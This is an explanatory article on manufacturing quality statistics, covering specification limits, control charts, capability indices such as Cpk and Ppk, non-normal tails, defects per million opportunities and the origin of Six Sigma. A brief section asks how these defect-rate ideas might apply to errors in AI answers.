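# Defect rates per million and process capability: what the error rates of engineered systems imply for software and AI answers

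## Defects, specifications and error rates: the basic terms

Quality control is the branch of manufacturing that deals with how often a product fails to meet its requirements, and why. Practitioners give the failure rate per hundred parts, or per million when failures are rare.

A homework problem that musicmar posted to an online physics forum, in *Statistics*, shows where such a rate comes from. A shaft for an optical storage drive should be 0.2500 inches in diameter, and the designer accepts anything within 0.0015 inches of that, so a good shaft measures between 0.2485 and 0.2515 inches. The machine's shafts average 0.2508 inches, slightly too thick, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.0005 inches. About 80,800 shafts in a million, or one in twelve, fall outside the limits. If the average were exactly 0.2500 inches and the spread stayed the same, the number would drop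 to 2,700.

The two limits, called the specification limits, are the smallest and largest values of a measured property that the customer or designer accepts. They depend on what the shaft has to do inside the drive, not on the machine. *Process Capability Indices* (Baudin, 2023) distinguishes what a process should do, which the limits express, from what it can do, which can be learned only by measuring its output.

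### Defects and defective units

A defect is one failure to meet one requirement. A defective unit is a unit (a part, a form, an answer) that contains at least one defect. If each shaft has only one dimension to check, the number of defects equals the number of defective shafts. When units have several requirements, the number of defects can be higher, because a unit with several defects still counts as one defective unit.

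Suppose an inspector checks a hundred insurance forms with twenty fields each. One form has a wrong postcode, a missing date and two swapped digits in the account number, and the other ninety-nine have no errors. The inspector has found three defects but only one defective unit. That means 1% of forms are defective, while 0.15% of fields (3 of 2,000) contain errors. Both figures are correct, though the second looks nearly seven times better. If the three errors had been on three different forms, the rate per field would still be 0.15%, but 3% of forms would be defective.

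A count of defects means little unless we know in how many places a defect could have occurred. Wheeler, in *What About Charts for Count Data?*, calls this the "area of opportunity" of a count, and the quality programme Six Sigma bases its measure, defects per million opportunities, on the same idea.

The meaning of "defect" varies between trades. Minitab's *What is an attributes control chart?* counts one scratch on a metal panel as a defect, though it may take several scratches before an inspector calls the whole panel defective. The 2015 vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Defect* entry, uses "nonconformity" for any failure to meet a requirement and reserves "defect" for a failure that relates to the intended or specified use, because the difference matters in liability cases. ISO's *Quality management*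 (2026) replaced that edition in May 2026 and modified some of its definitions. Leavengood and Reeb (2015), in *Statistical Process Control*, a guide for wood products firms, also prefer "nonconforming" and mention lawsuits that depended on confusion over the terms. People who count failures on a shop floor mostly call any nonconformity a defect, so a shaft one ten-thousandth of an inch over the limit has a defect even if the drive would run perfectly well with it.

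### The mean, the standard deviation and the normal curve

The mean is the average, and the standard deviation measures how far individual values typically lie from it. Suppose five shafts measure 0.2503, 0.2503, 0.2508, 0.2513 and 0.2513 inches. Their mean is 0.2508 inches. Their distances from the mean, in ten-thousandths of an inch, are 5, 5, 0, 5 and 5, and the squares of those distances add up to 100. This total is divided by four, one fewer than the number of shafts, to correct for having calculated the mean from the same five measurements. The result is 25, and its square root is 5, so the standard deviation is 0.0005 inches, the figure in the homework problem.

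When many small, independent influences add up, measurements tend to cluster symmetrically around the mean in a bell shape called the normal curve. The curve is convenient because the mean and the standard deviation determine it completely, as a lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course points out. About 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, 95% within two and 99.73% within three. The remaining 0.27%, or 27 in 10,000, lie more than three standard deviations away.

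The shaft's upper limit of 0.2515 inches is 0.0007 inches above the mean, or 1.4 standard deviations, and about 8.08% of the area under the normal curve lies beyond that point. The lower limit is 4.6 standard deviations below the mean, and only about two shafts in a million would fall below it, so nearly all the rejects are too thick. Moving the mean down 0.0008 inches to 0.2500 would put both limits three standard deviations away and cut the reject rate to 0.27%, about a thirtieth of its previous level.

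Measuring in standard deviations also makes it possible to compare different kinds of parts. Eastern Illinois University's *TEC 5970/INT 5970 Problem Solving* gives the example of a gyro drive shaft with limits of 1,140 ± 10 and a standard deviation of 4.73. The limits are 2.1 standard deviations from the middle, so even a perfectly centred process would put about 3.4% of shafts outside them. The index Cpk expresses the same comparison as a single number.

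All of this holds only as far as the normal curve fits the measurements. The fit is usually good near the middle, where most of the data are, but less certain at the far edges, where the rejects are.

### Stable processes and disturbed ones

The figure of 80,800 per million also rests on the assumption that tomorrow's shafts will vary as today's do. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, made that assumption central to the subject. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) asks the reader to write the letter a repeatedly. No two come out the same, but the variation stays within limits, so one person's a's remain recognisably different from another's. Shewhart calls a phenomenon controlled when past experience allows us to predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. Most people would bet on roughly how many heads a hundred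 coin tosses will give thirty years from now, but few would bet on the price of their favourite stock on the same day.

Variation in a process has two kinds of cause. Engineers now use the term common causes for the many small influences that are always present. Shewhart used the term assignable cause for a particular event that somebody could trace. SAS's *Uses of Shewhart Charts* gives the failure of one machine and a wrongly recorded measurement as examples. A process is stable, or "in control", when its variation stays within predictable limits over time.

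Shewhart gives a year of inspection results for two telephone products. Inspectors found 63 defective units among 5,797 of type A (1.09%) and 17 among 1,792 of type B (0.95%). The yearly rates are similar, but type A's rate varied during the year. It had 15 defective units out of 498 in May (3.0%) and 13 out of 465 in October (2.8%), while the rate for the other ten months combined was 0.72%. The yearly rate of 1.09% therefore overstates the rate for those ten months and greatly understates it for May and October.

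Type B also had months that looked bad, such as February, when 3 of 99 units were defective, again 3.0%. But rates from samples this small vary a lot by chance. Leavengood and Reeb describe the usual way to allow for this, which is to set limits three standard deviations above and below the average rate. For a rate *p* in samples of *n* units, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With the average monthly sample of each product, the upper limit is about 2.5% of units for type A and 3.3% for type B. Type A exceeded its limit in May and October, and type B did not exceed its limit in any month. In course notes at Auburn University, Maghsoodloo suggests that the choice of three standard deviations most likely came first and that its false-alarm rate, 27 in 10,000 under a normal curve, followed from it.

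Next month's defect rate for type A depends on whether whatever happened in May and October happens again, which the 1.09% average doesn't help predict. For type B, a forecast of about 1%, with single months running up to 3%, is reasonable, though it rests on only seventeen failures.

Shewhart's evidence that this way of sorting causes is useful comes from the telephone plant. Engineers followed about thirty items, made in lots of millions a year, and looked for a cause whenever a monthly defect rate fell outside its limits. Between 1923–24 and late 1926, the share of results under control rose from 68% to 84%, and the average share of defective units fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other improvements in the plant over the same years. Shewhart also concedes that it supports the idea that points outside the limits have causes worth finding,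 but leaves open whether points inside them do too. A second case partly addresses that question. Researchers took 204 resistance readings on a new insulating material, averaged them in groups of four, and found several averages outside the limits. They traced and removed several causes, after which every point in a fresh series fell inside the limits, and considerable further searching found no more causes.

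As Baudin notes, a process can be stable, or in control, while its ordinary fluctuations exceed the specification limits. The shaft machine may well be stable, in which case it will keep spoiling one shaft in twelve until somebody adjusts it. Even so, Sutherland (2005), in *Quality Engineering*, tells students never to assess how well a process meets its specification until it is in control.

### Base rates and reference classes

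Shewhart's favourite example of order among unpredictable events was death. Nobody can tell whether a given person will die within the year, but the death rate in a large group changes little over long periods. Shewhart expected the rate to grow steadier as the people in the group, and their surroundings, became more alike. Such a rate is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a class of comparable past cases. Someone has to choose that class, which is called the reference class.

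How test results are grouped can change the defect rate a good deal. Leavengood and Reeb describe a fictional firm that makes wooden handles and tests 2,000 of them, half birch and half poplar, at two moisture levels and with old and new tooling. The rate of out-of-specification handles is different for each way of grouping the results.

| Reference class | Handles out of specification | Rate per handle |
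|---|---|---|
| All handles | 216 of 2,000 | 10.8% |
| Birch | 131 of 1,000 | 13.1% |
| Birch at 12% moisture | 78 of 500 | 15.6% |
| Birch at 12% moisture, new tooling | 41 of 250 | 16.4% |
| Poplar at 6% moisture, new tooling | 15 of 250 | 6.0% |

Suppose the next handle is birch, at 12% moisture, cut with the new tooling. It belongs to the first four classes, so 10.8%, 13.1%, 15.6% and 16.4% are all true base rates for it. The narrowest class resembles the handle most closely but contains the fewest cases, and chance could easily produce the difference between 15.6% and 16.4% in 250 handles. A sensible forecaster would probably say "about 16%" and not divide the classes further. The overall rate of 10.8% would be a poor forecast, too low for this handle and too high for the poplar handles.

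A mixture of this kind can also look like a stable process on a control chart, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of stability. Leavengood and Reeb plotted all forty batches of fifty handles on one chart with an upper limit of 24%. No batch exceeded the limit, even though the experimenters had deliberately changed the wood, the moisture and the tooling. Leavengood and Reeb's explanation is that the differences were not dramatic and that the charts are not very sensitive when samples are small.

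### Ways of writing a rate

Engineers switch units as failures get rarer. One row of the reject table in *What is Process Capability?*, from the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs from 0.27% through 64 parts per million (ppm) to 2 parts per billion (ppb). Here ppm means failures per million items, and ppb means failures per thousand million. People who run computer services or power supplies prefer to state the success rate and count its nines, so 99.9% is "three nines".

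| Failures, percent | One in | Parts per million | Parts per billion | Success rate and "nines" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 | 90%, one nine |
| 8.08% (the shaft as made) | 12 | 80,800 | 80,800,000 | 91.92%, one nine |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 99%, two nines |
| 0.27% (the shaft if centred) | 370 | 2,700 | 2,700,000 | 99.73%, two nines |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9%, three nines |
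| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 99.99%, four nines |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 99.999%, five nines |
| 0.0001% | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9999%, six nines |
| 0.0000001% | 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 | 99.9999999%, nine nines |

Each extra nine means a tenth as many failures, so a 99.99% success rate has a tenth of the failures of a 99.9% rate. The table converts the size of a rate but doesn't change what the rate is measured over, so rates with different denominators aren't interchangeable. Three nines per shaft means one bad shaft in a thousand, while three nines of running time for a website means nearly nine hours a year out of service.

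### From shafts to AI answers

A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and answers by generating likely continuations. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Both make mistakes, which people already discuss as rates. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the release that announced the second International AI Safety Report, reports that hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact, have become less common.

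"Less common" is a claim about a rate, so it needs a denominator. A page-long answer with three false sentences poses the same problem as the insurance form, and the problem is harder because the answer isn't already divided into fields. A model that is wrong on 1% of answers overall may, like the handle factory, be wrong far more often on one kind of question than on another. An answer also has no measured dimension such as a diameter, so it is not obvious what would serve as specification limits. The question is which of the manufacturers' ideas carry over to AI answers and which depend on things that only a factory has.

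## Process capability: predicting a defect rate from measurements

The forecast for the shaft machine needed the two specification limits, the mean and the standard deviation. A process capability index combines these four numbers into one that measures how well the natural variation of a stable process fits inside the limits. The index has no units, so a buyer can set the same minimum for a shaft's diameter and a bag's fill weight. Car makers have long required their suppliers to meet such minimums.

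### Cp, Cpk and Cpm

The simplest index, Cp, divides the width of the specification by the width of the process. Engineers take the process width to be six standard deviations, which covers nearly all of a normal curve. With USL and LSL for the upper and lower specification limits and σ for the standard deviation:

Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

NIST gives the example of a process with specification limits of 8 and 20, a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 2. Cp is 1.0 because the specification is 12 units wide, the same as six standard deviations of the process. If the mean were 14, halfway between the limits, 0.27% of parts would fall outside them. That rate doesn't apply with the mean at 16, but Cp is the same because it doesn't take the mean into account. It would still be 1.0 if the mean were 40 and every part were scrap.

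Cpk does take account of it. It is the distance from the process mean, μ, to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations:

Cpk = the smaller of (USL − μ) / 3σ and (μ − LSL) / 3σ

The upper limit is 4 units from the mean, which gives 4/6, or 0.67. The lower limit is 8 units away, which gives 1.33. Cpk is the smaller of the two, 0.67. Under the normal curve, about 22,750 parts per million would fall above the upper limit, which is two standard deviations from the mean, and 32 would fall below the lower one. The total, about 22,800 rejects per million, is more than eight times what the same machine would produce if it were centred.

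Moving the mean to 14 would bring this process up to a Cpk of 1.0. So would leaving the mean at 16 and cutting the standard deviation from 2 to 1.33, though that is usually harder. Moving the mean gives 2,700 rejects per million, half beyond each limit, while cutting the standard deviation gives 1,350, all beyond the upper limit. So even if the measurements follow a perfect normal curve, Cpk determines the defect rate only to within a factor of two.

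Some buyers care how close a part is to its ideal value, as well as whether it passes. Cpm adds the distance between the mean and a target, T, to the spread:

Cpm = (USL − LSL) / 6√(σ² + (μ − T)²)

With a target of 14, NIST's process has a Cpm of 0.71. If the standard deviation were only 0.5 and the mean were still 16, Cpk would be 2.67 and practically every part would pass. Cpm would be only 0.97, because the parts would still be about two units off target.

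Some properties have only one limit. A weld, for instance, has a minimum strength but no maximum. In such cases engineers calculate Cpk from that limit alone.

### From an index to a defect rate

NIST's table gives the reject rate for a centred process at each Cp. The last column below adds the rate when the mean is one standard deviation off centre, as in the example with limits of 8 and 20.

| Specification width | Cp | Share of specification the process fills | Rejects per million parts, centred | Rejects per million parts, one standard deviation off centre |
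|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6σ | 1.00 | 100% | 2,700 | 22,800 |
| 8σ | 1.33 | 75% | 64 | 1,350 |
| 10σ | 1.66 | 60% | 0.6 | 32 |
| 12σ | 2.00 | 50% | 0.002 (2 per billion) | 0.3 |

Halving the standard deviation moves a centred process from the top row to the bottom row and cuts its rejects by a factor of more than a million. The same small shift in the mean has a larger proportional effect on a better process, multiplying the reject rate by eight in the top row and by well over a hundred in the bottom row. Six Sigma's published rates include a shift of 1.5 standard deviations to allow for drift.

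According to Parendo (2025), an engineer and statistician at Collins Aerospace, companies commonly require a minimum of 1.33 or 1.67. According to the table, a minimum of 1.33 should mean no more than 64 rejects per million. Whether a supplier who reports 1.33 stays near or below that rate depends on which standard deviation the supplier used in the formula, whether the process is stable, how many parts the supplier measured and whether the normal curve fits.

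### Pp and Ppk

Inspectors usually measure parts in small groups made one after another, called subgroups, which allows two estimates of the standard deviation. The first uses only the variation within each subgroup, so it reflects how much the machine varies over a few minutes. The second pools all the measurements, so it also includes any shifts between subgroups, caused for example by a new batch of steel or a change of operator. Under a common convention, Cp and Cpk use the within-subgroup estimate, while the performance indices Pp and Ppk use the same formulas with the estimate from all the data.

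*Understanding Process Capability Indices*, by Steiner, Abraham and MacKay, calculates both Cpk and Ppk for the diameter of part of an output shaft. The limits were 25 microns either side of nominal. The factory made 300 shafts in batches of twelve, and an inspector measured the first four of each batch, 100 in all. The range within each group of four (largest value minus smallest) averaged 9.76 microns. Dividing this by 2.059, the standard factor for groups of four, gives a within-group standard deviation of 4.74 microns. The standard deviation of all 100 values was 6.11 microns. The mean was 0.74 microns from nominal, so Cpk, which uses the within-group figure, is 1.71, and Ppk, which uses the overall figure, is 1.32.

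No shaft in the sample was out of specification. The car industry's cut-offs at the time were 1.33 and 1.67, so the process looked excellent by its Cpk of 1.71 but slightly substandard by its Ppk of 1.32. If the measurements follow a normal curve, that Cpk implies about 0.15 defects per million beyond the nearer specification limit, and that Ppk implies about 36.

Steiner and colleagues then altered the data to show what caused the gap between Cpk and Ppk. One subgroup's average was far above the others and outside the control limits. They lowered all four of its values by 12.5 microns and raised the values in two low subgroups by 6.25 microns each, which left every subgroup's range and the overall mean unchanged. Cpk stayed at 1.71 because it doesn't measure variation between subgroups, while Ppk rose to 1.48. They recommend using Ppk in every case because the customer receives all the variation,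 whatever its source.

Parendo reports that many practitioners still prefer Cpk when they approve a new process, because it shows what the process could do without shifts or drifts. Cpk is reasonable for that purpose, but it predicts too few defects for customers when the process does shift or drift. NIST calculates what it calls Cpk from the standard deviation of the whole sample. This makes little difference if the process is stable, because the whole-sample and within-subgroup estimates of the standard deviation then nearly agree.

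The car industry has recently tightened its rules on when a supplier may report Cpk. In July 2026 the American and German industry associations published a joint manual to replace their separate ones, as AIAG's *International Cooperation for Higher Quality* (2026) announced. According to *Release of AIAG VDA SPC Manual 1st Edition*, a summary by the certification company DQS, a supplier whose control chart shows a special cause, and whose process is therefore not stable, must report Pp and Ppk instead of Cpk. The manual also introduces a separate index, Cw, for variation within subgroups.

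### When the process is not stable

Wheeler (2026), in *Making Sense of Observational Data*, gives an example of how badly a capability index can mislead when the process is unstable. The data are 200 measurements from a run of 20,000 parts, with specification limits of 0 and 30. The mean was 18.24 and the standard deviation of all the data was 8.77, which gives a Ppk of 0.47. The standard deviation within subgroups of five was only 2.32, which gives a Cpk of about 1.7. Under the normal curve, that Cpk implies less than one defect per million, but 18 of the 200 measurements were out of specification, which is 9%, or about 90,000 per million.

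The average was swinging during the run, and the swings were growing. The machine varied little from one part to the next, so a within-subgroup index described how the process could have performed with a steady average, not how it was performing. According to Wheeler, the manufacturer found and removed the cause of the swings, and the output then fitted well within the limits.

Ppk came much closer to the truth here, but like the yearly average for Shewhart's type A telephone product, it is little help in predicting the next run. It also depends on when the inspector takes the samples. Steiner and colleagues describe a cutting tool that wears, so the parts drift steadily towards one limit until someone replaces the tool. An inspector who measures five parts just after each tool change will see a steady process and calculate a high index, even though the parts made at the end of each tool's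 life are out of specification. Sampling across whole tool cycles avoids the error. Regular drift like this need not cause any defects if the factory changes its tools early enough.

Wheeler estimates from 56 years of experience that about one data set in ten comes from a stable process. The true share may be higher, because a consultant probably sees more troubled processes than healthy ones. But ISO's *Statistical methods in process management* (2026) notes that processes very rarely stay stable and normally distributed over time, and it provides separate models for means and spreads that change, systematically or at random. According to Parendo, companies do not always check stability and normality, especially when software calculates the indices for thousands of properties at once.

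### How much a sample of 50 can tell

Even with a stable process and a normal curve, the index is only an estimate. Another fifty parts from the same machine would give a slightly different mean and standard deviation. NIST gives a common approximation for the 95% interval around an estimated Cpk from *n* parts:

Cpk ± 1.96 × √(1/(9*n*) + Cpk²/(2(*n* − 1)))

The first term under the square root reflects uncertainty about the mean, and the second reflects uncertainty about the standard deviation. For an estimated Cpk of 1.33 from 50 parts, the terms are 0.0022 and 0.0181, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the standard deviation. The interval runs from about 1.05 to 1.61.

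A modest difference in Cpk can mean a large difference in the defect rate. A Cpk of 1.05 corresponds to about 800 defects per million beyond the nearer limit, 1.33 to about 33, and 1.61 to fewer than one.

| Parts measured | 95% interval for an estimated Cpk of 1.33 | Defects per million beyond the nearer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.93 to 1.73 | 2,600 to 0.1 |
| 50 | 1.05 to 1.61 | 800 to 0.7 |
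| 100 | 1.13 to 1.53 | 340 to 2 |
| 500 | 1.24 to 1.42 | 97 to 11 |

NIST notes that 50 independent values are usually considered "large enough" but recommends at least 100 for capability studies, as do Steiner and colleagues. Even with 100 parts, the highest plausible defect rate is more than a hundred times the lowest.

A process whose true Cpk is exactly 1.33 will miss a requirement of 1.33 in roughly half of all samples, and *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) treats approval decisions near the threshold as unstable for this reason. To be fairly sure that the true value is at least 1.33, a supplier who measures 50 parts needs an estimate of about 1.67. The car industry's rules of the 1990s happened to require a Ppk above 1.67 for a new part, and a Cpk of at least 1.33 once production was running. ISO now recommends reporting the interval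 along with the index wherever possible.

### When the measurements do not follow a normal curve

Two processes can have the same mean and standard deviation, and so the same capability index, yet different defect rates. Steiner and colleagues compare a symmetrical process with one that has a long tail on one side and produces more parts out of specification. In *Process Performance Indices for Non-Normal Distributions*, Levinson (2015) repeats a joke among quality engineers about a centred "Six Sigma" process that delivers 580 defects per million opportunities, and says this can really happen. The normal curve predicts one defect per billion at each limit for such a process.

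NIST offers two remedies for data that are not normal. One is to transform the data until they look normal, which engineers often do with the Box-Cox transformation. The other is to use percentiles instead of the standard deviation. Engineers find the points that cut off 0.135% of values at each end of the actual distribution, as three standard deviations do on a normal curve. The percentile index compares the distance from the median to each specification limit with the distance from the median to the point on that side. For normal data, this index equals the ordinary Cpk.

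In a sample of 250 parts, on average only about a third of one part should lie beyond the upper cut-off point. That is too few to locate the point from the data alone, so somebody has to choose a curve and estimate the point from it.

Wheeler (2026), in *The Problem With Sigma Levels*, shows how much depends on that choice. He fitted three standard skewed curves, the lognormal, the gamma and the Weibull, to 250 values with a mean of 7.4, a standard deviation of 5.2 and a maximum of 27. The values have a lower limit, so the histogram has a long tail on the right. The curves differ somewhat at the left edge but look almost identical in the upper tail. The table gives the defects per million that each curve predicts above three possible upper limits, with the normal curve added for comparison.

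| Curve | Upper limit 28.5 (Ppk 1.35) | Upper limit 33.5 (Ppk 1.67) | Upper limit 39.5 (Ppk 2.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 8,262 | 4,075 | 1,870 |
| Gamma | 3,808 | 1,130 | 257 |
| Weibull | 1,947 | 357 | 39 |
| Normal | 25 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |

At the first limit, the highest of Wheeler's three predictions is more than four times the lowest, and at the widest limit it is 48 times the lowest. (The parameters Wheeler states for the gamma and Weibull curves give about 3,930 and 1,530 at the first limit, so the spread there is slightly wider than in Wheeler's predictions.) The percentile index has the same weakness. At the first limit it is 0.62 with the lognormal curve and 0.98 with the Weibull.

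Wheeler argues that the data don't support estimates as precise as any of these figures. None of the 250 values exceeded 27, so the observed rate beyond each limit is zero, and a 95% interval that doesn't assume a particular curve runs up to about 19,000 per million. By the same method, supporting a claim of 100 per million would take at least 48,000 measurements. Wheeler calls an estimate "worthless" when its uncertainty is hundreds of times its size, and advises engineers to disbelieve any rate below one per thousand that comes from a fitted curve.

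In a comment on Wheeler's *Estimating the Fraction Nonconforming* (2011), David Herrera objected to an earlier version of this argument. Engineers do not pick curves at random, Herrera wrote, but use statistical tests to find the one that fits best. That is true, and such a test might well identify one of the three curves here as the best fit. But the result would depend mostly on the region where the data are, and these curves differ most at the left edge. A better fit there is weak evidence about the right-hand tail beyond 27, unless there is a physical reason to expect one curve and not another.

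John Ramberg, an engineering professor, defended Six Sigma in Quality Digest in 2000 against critics who had complained that real processes are not normally distributed. Ramberg agreed that they are not, but argued that any realistic alternative, such as a lognormal curve or a mixture of several normal ones, predicts many more parts outside the limits than a normal curve does, which strengthens the case for wide margins.

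Wheeler's table supports this. All three skewed curves predict at least 75 times as many defects as the normal curve at the first limit, and the gap grows as the limit moves out. At distant limits, where defect rates are low, the table contradicts a remark in Wheeler's own article that the normal curve gives the worst case most of the time. The remark can be right for a limit close to the mean: one standard deviation above it, the normal curve predicts 16% out of specification and the lognormal about 13%. Ramberg's "any" is also too strong. A tool that wears but is always replaced in time can produce parts spread evenly over a range with hard edges, and such a process may have no defects where the normal curve predicts thousands.

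Ramberg gives a good reason to want a wide margin, but Wheeler's argument is a good reason not to predict a defect rate from it. Every curve in the table predicts fewer defects as the limit moves out, so an engineer who widens the margin can expect an improvement without knowing which curve is right. But the engineer cannot justify quoting a rate of a few per million from 250 measurements. Ramberg's argument makes that rate even harder to defend, because if realistic curves have fatter tails, the normal curve's figure is too low.

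Wheeler's word "worthless" is still a bit strong. The interval up to 19,000 per million is based only on the count of parts beyond the limit, not on how the other 250 values thin out towards it. All three curves that fit those values give a rate of 8,262 per million or less. Other curves might also fit and give a higher rate, but an engineer deciding whether to inspect every part would be right to give these estimates some weight.

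Ramberg also thought stability was probably more important than the shape of the curve, and Wheeler's oscillating process supports that. Fitting a lognormal curve to those 200 measurements changed the estimated defect rate from 9% to 9.85%, whereas finding the cause of the oscillation brought the output inside the limits.

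## Defects per million opportunities and the Six Sigma target of 3.4

Capability indices need a measured property such as a diameter, but much of what organisations produce has none. A field on an insurance form is either right or wrong, so people count defects instead. Six Sigma, which began at Motorola in the 1980s, converts the count into defects per million opportunities (DPMO), so that managers can compare defect rates across products as different as insurance forms and pagers. Its best-known target is 3.4 DPMO.

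### From a count of defects to a rate

Suppose an inspector checks 100 forms and finds 30 errors. Defects per unit (DPU) is the number of defects divided by the number of units inspected, here 30/100, or 0.3 per form. Defects per opportunity (DPO) also divides by the number of opportunities in each unit. An opportunity is one place in a unit where a defect could occur and the inspector would count it. If each of a form's 20 fields is an opportunity, the 100 forms have 2,000, and the DPO is 30/2,000, or 0.015. Multiplying by a million gives the DPMO:

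DPMO = 1,000,000 × defects / (units × opportunities per unit) = 15,000

Yield is the share of units with no defects. The inspector could find it by counting the clean forms. Someone who knows only the total of 30 errors can estimate it with the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of events when events are rare and independent. The chance that a unit has no defects is then e^(−DPU), where e is about 2.718. For a DPU of 0.3 this is 0.74, so about 74 forms should be clean. The 30 errors should fall on only about 26 forms because a few forms have more than one.

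An article on iSixSigma, a website for Six Sigma practitioners, shows why the Poisson formula works. If a product has a DPU of 1 and each unit is divided into ten regions, each region has a one-in-ten chance of a defect. The chance that all ten are free of defects is 0.9^10, or 34.9%. With a hundred regions and a one-in-a-hundred chance in each, it is 36.6%. The Poisson formula gives 36.8%, which the other figures approach as the regions get smaller. The number of regions has little effect as long as the DPU stays the same.

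The formula assumes that errors are scattered randomly. If all 30 errors were on three forms, the DPU would still be 0.3, but 97% of the forms would be clean.

### The choice of opportunity

If the manager instead counts each character on the form as an opportunity, and each of the 30 errors is one wrong character, the DPMO falls from 15,000 to 1,500, because the same 100 forms, at 200 characters each, contain 20,000 opportunities. The "sigma level", which restates DPMO on a scale where higher is better, rises from 3.7 to 4.5. About 74% of the forms are error-free under either count.

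The manager could lower the rate further by counting even more opportunities. At 88,000 per form, the manager could report 3.4 DPMO while a quarter of the forms still had errors.

Six Sigma practitioners have proposed several rules against inflating the count of opportunities, which "waters down" the DPMO, according to the iSixSigma article on the Poisson formula. One rule is that a possible cause of a defect is not an opportunity. A wrong postcode may come from a misheard phone call or an out-of-date database, but the inspector can find only one wrong postcode, so the field counts as one opportunity.

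Mikel Harry, an engineer who developed Six Sigma at Motorola, proposed a stricter rule. In his definition on iSixSigma, a characteristic counts as an opportunity only if it is critical to quality, the process has produced it, and somebody actively verifies it. Critical-to-quality characteristics are the vital features of a product, such as the strength of a material. The 200 characters would then count only if each one were vital and an inspector checked it. ISO's *Quantitative methods in process improvement* (2011), the international standard for Six Sigma projects, likewise includes symbols for the number of critical-to-quality characteristics and the number of units surveyed. ISO has since confirmed the standard as current.

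Another iSixSigma article gives a counterexample to Harry's rule from Motorola itself. The company held up its "bandit" pager line in Boynton Beach, Florida, as a model of Six Sigma thinking, and proudly claimed that nobody tested or inspected the pagers before they shipped. Under Harry's rule, the line would have no opportunities and therefore no sigma level. The article contains no better definition, only a request for one from readers. A manager could treat a customer's complaint as the check, but the figure would then omit any defect that no customer reported.

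The same article recommends a simple method of counting defects that is uniform across the organisation, and says that only managers who compare unlike goods or services need to count opportunities. A team improving one process can track its own defects. In the article's example, Herman's office group matches invoices to purchase orders and gets about 5% of them wrong, while Gary's compiles complicated reports for government agencies and has to redo about 20% of its work. According to the article, Gary's group is ten times as free of error after allowing for the complexity of its work, though senior managers would normally ask Gary to perform like Herman.

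That conclusion requires Gary's work to contain about forty times as many opportunities per item as Herman's, and the article gives no count. With ten times as many, Gary's group would be only two and a half times as good per opportunity, and with four times as many the two groups would be equal. The adjustment is reasonable, but its result depends entirely on the count. A uniform counting rule at least prevents Gary from choosing a count that favors his group, but it makes two companies' DPMO figures comparable only if both use the same rule. A reader who also has the DPU or the yield can recognize most of these distortions.

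### Many steps, many chances to fail

Counting opportunities is more useful for showing how small defect rates build up. If a product goes through ten steps, each with one opportunity and a DPMO of 66,807, then 93.3% of units get through any one step without a defect, but only half get through all ten (0.933^10 ≈ 0.50). Multiplying the yields of the steps gives this figure, called the rolled throughput yield. A factory that repairs defects as it goes may still ship nearly every unit, which is one reason to calculate the rolled throughput yield as well as the share of units that pass at the end.

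| DPMO at each step | Sigma level | Yield after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66,807 | 3 | 93.3% | 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 6,210 | 4 | 99.4% | 94% | 54% | 0.2% |
| 233 | 5 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 98% | 79% |
| 3.4 | 6 | 99.9997% | 99.997% | 99.97% | 99.7% |

A DPMO of 233 is excellent for a product with ten steps, but for one with a thousand steps it means that about a fifth of units have at least one defect. Like the Poisson formula, these yields assume that defects at different steps are independent. If defects tend to cluster in the same units, more units will have none.

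### How Motorola chose six

According to the Pyzdek Institute, a Japanese firm took over one of Motorola's television factories in the United States and was soon making sets with one-twentieth as many defects. Bill Smith, a reliability engineer at Motorola, noticed that the company's systems failed in use far more often than the final product tests had predicted, according to Ramberg in Quality Digest.

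Motorola's design rule at the time left a 25% margin, with the specification limits four standard deviations from the target (a Cp of 1.33). Such a process, if centred, should put only about 63 parts per million outside the limits. Smith thought the failures came partly from growing complexity, since a product with more parts has more chances to fail. Ramberg adds that Wernher von Braun had noted the same effect in the American space programme, where a system with many components needed each one to be almost perfect.

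Smith's other explanation was that process means do not stay on target. Harry, who was working at Motorola when the two met in 1985, recalls on iSixSigma that Smith put the typical shift at about 1.5 standard deviations. A shift of that size would bring a limit from four standard deviations away to 2.5 and raise the defect rate from 63 to about 6,210 per million.

A product with 100 independent characteristics, each with 63 defects per million, would be free of defects 99.4% of the time. If drift raised each rate to 6,210 per million, that would fall to 54%. Smith proposed doubling the margin to 50%, which puts the limits six standard deviations from the target. The same drift would then leave 3.4 defects per million for each characteristic, and 99.97% of products would be free of defects.

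Smith persuaded Robert Galvin, Motorola's chief executive, to adopt six sigma as a company goal. According to Ramberg, Harry observed that Motorola hit a "five sigma wall". It could reach three sigma by controlling its own processes and four or five by training its suppliers, but it reached six sigma only when its designers learned to make products that tolerate variation. In 1988 Galvin credited Six Sigma when accepting the first Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award at the White House, and companies including General Electric, 3M and IBM later adopted it.

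### Where 3.4 comes from

If a normally distributed process has a standard deviation of 1, limits at −6 and +6, and a mean exactly on its target of 0, about one part per billion falls beyond each limit, or 2 per billion in all. If the mean shifts to 1.5, the upper limit is 4.5 standard deviations away, and 3.4 parts per million fall beyond it. The lower limit is then 7.5 standard deviations away, and practically nothing falls below it. The defect rate of a "six sigma" process is therefore the tail beyond 4.5 standard deviations, which is about 1,700 times the rate for a centred process.

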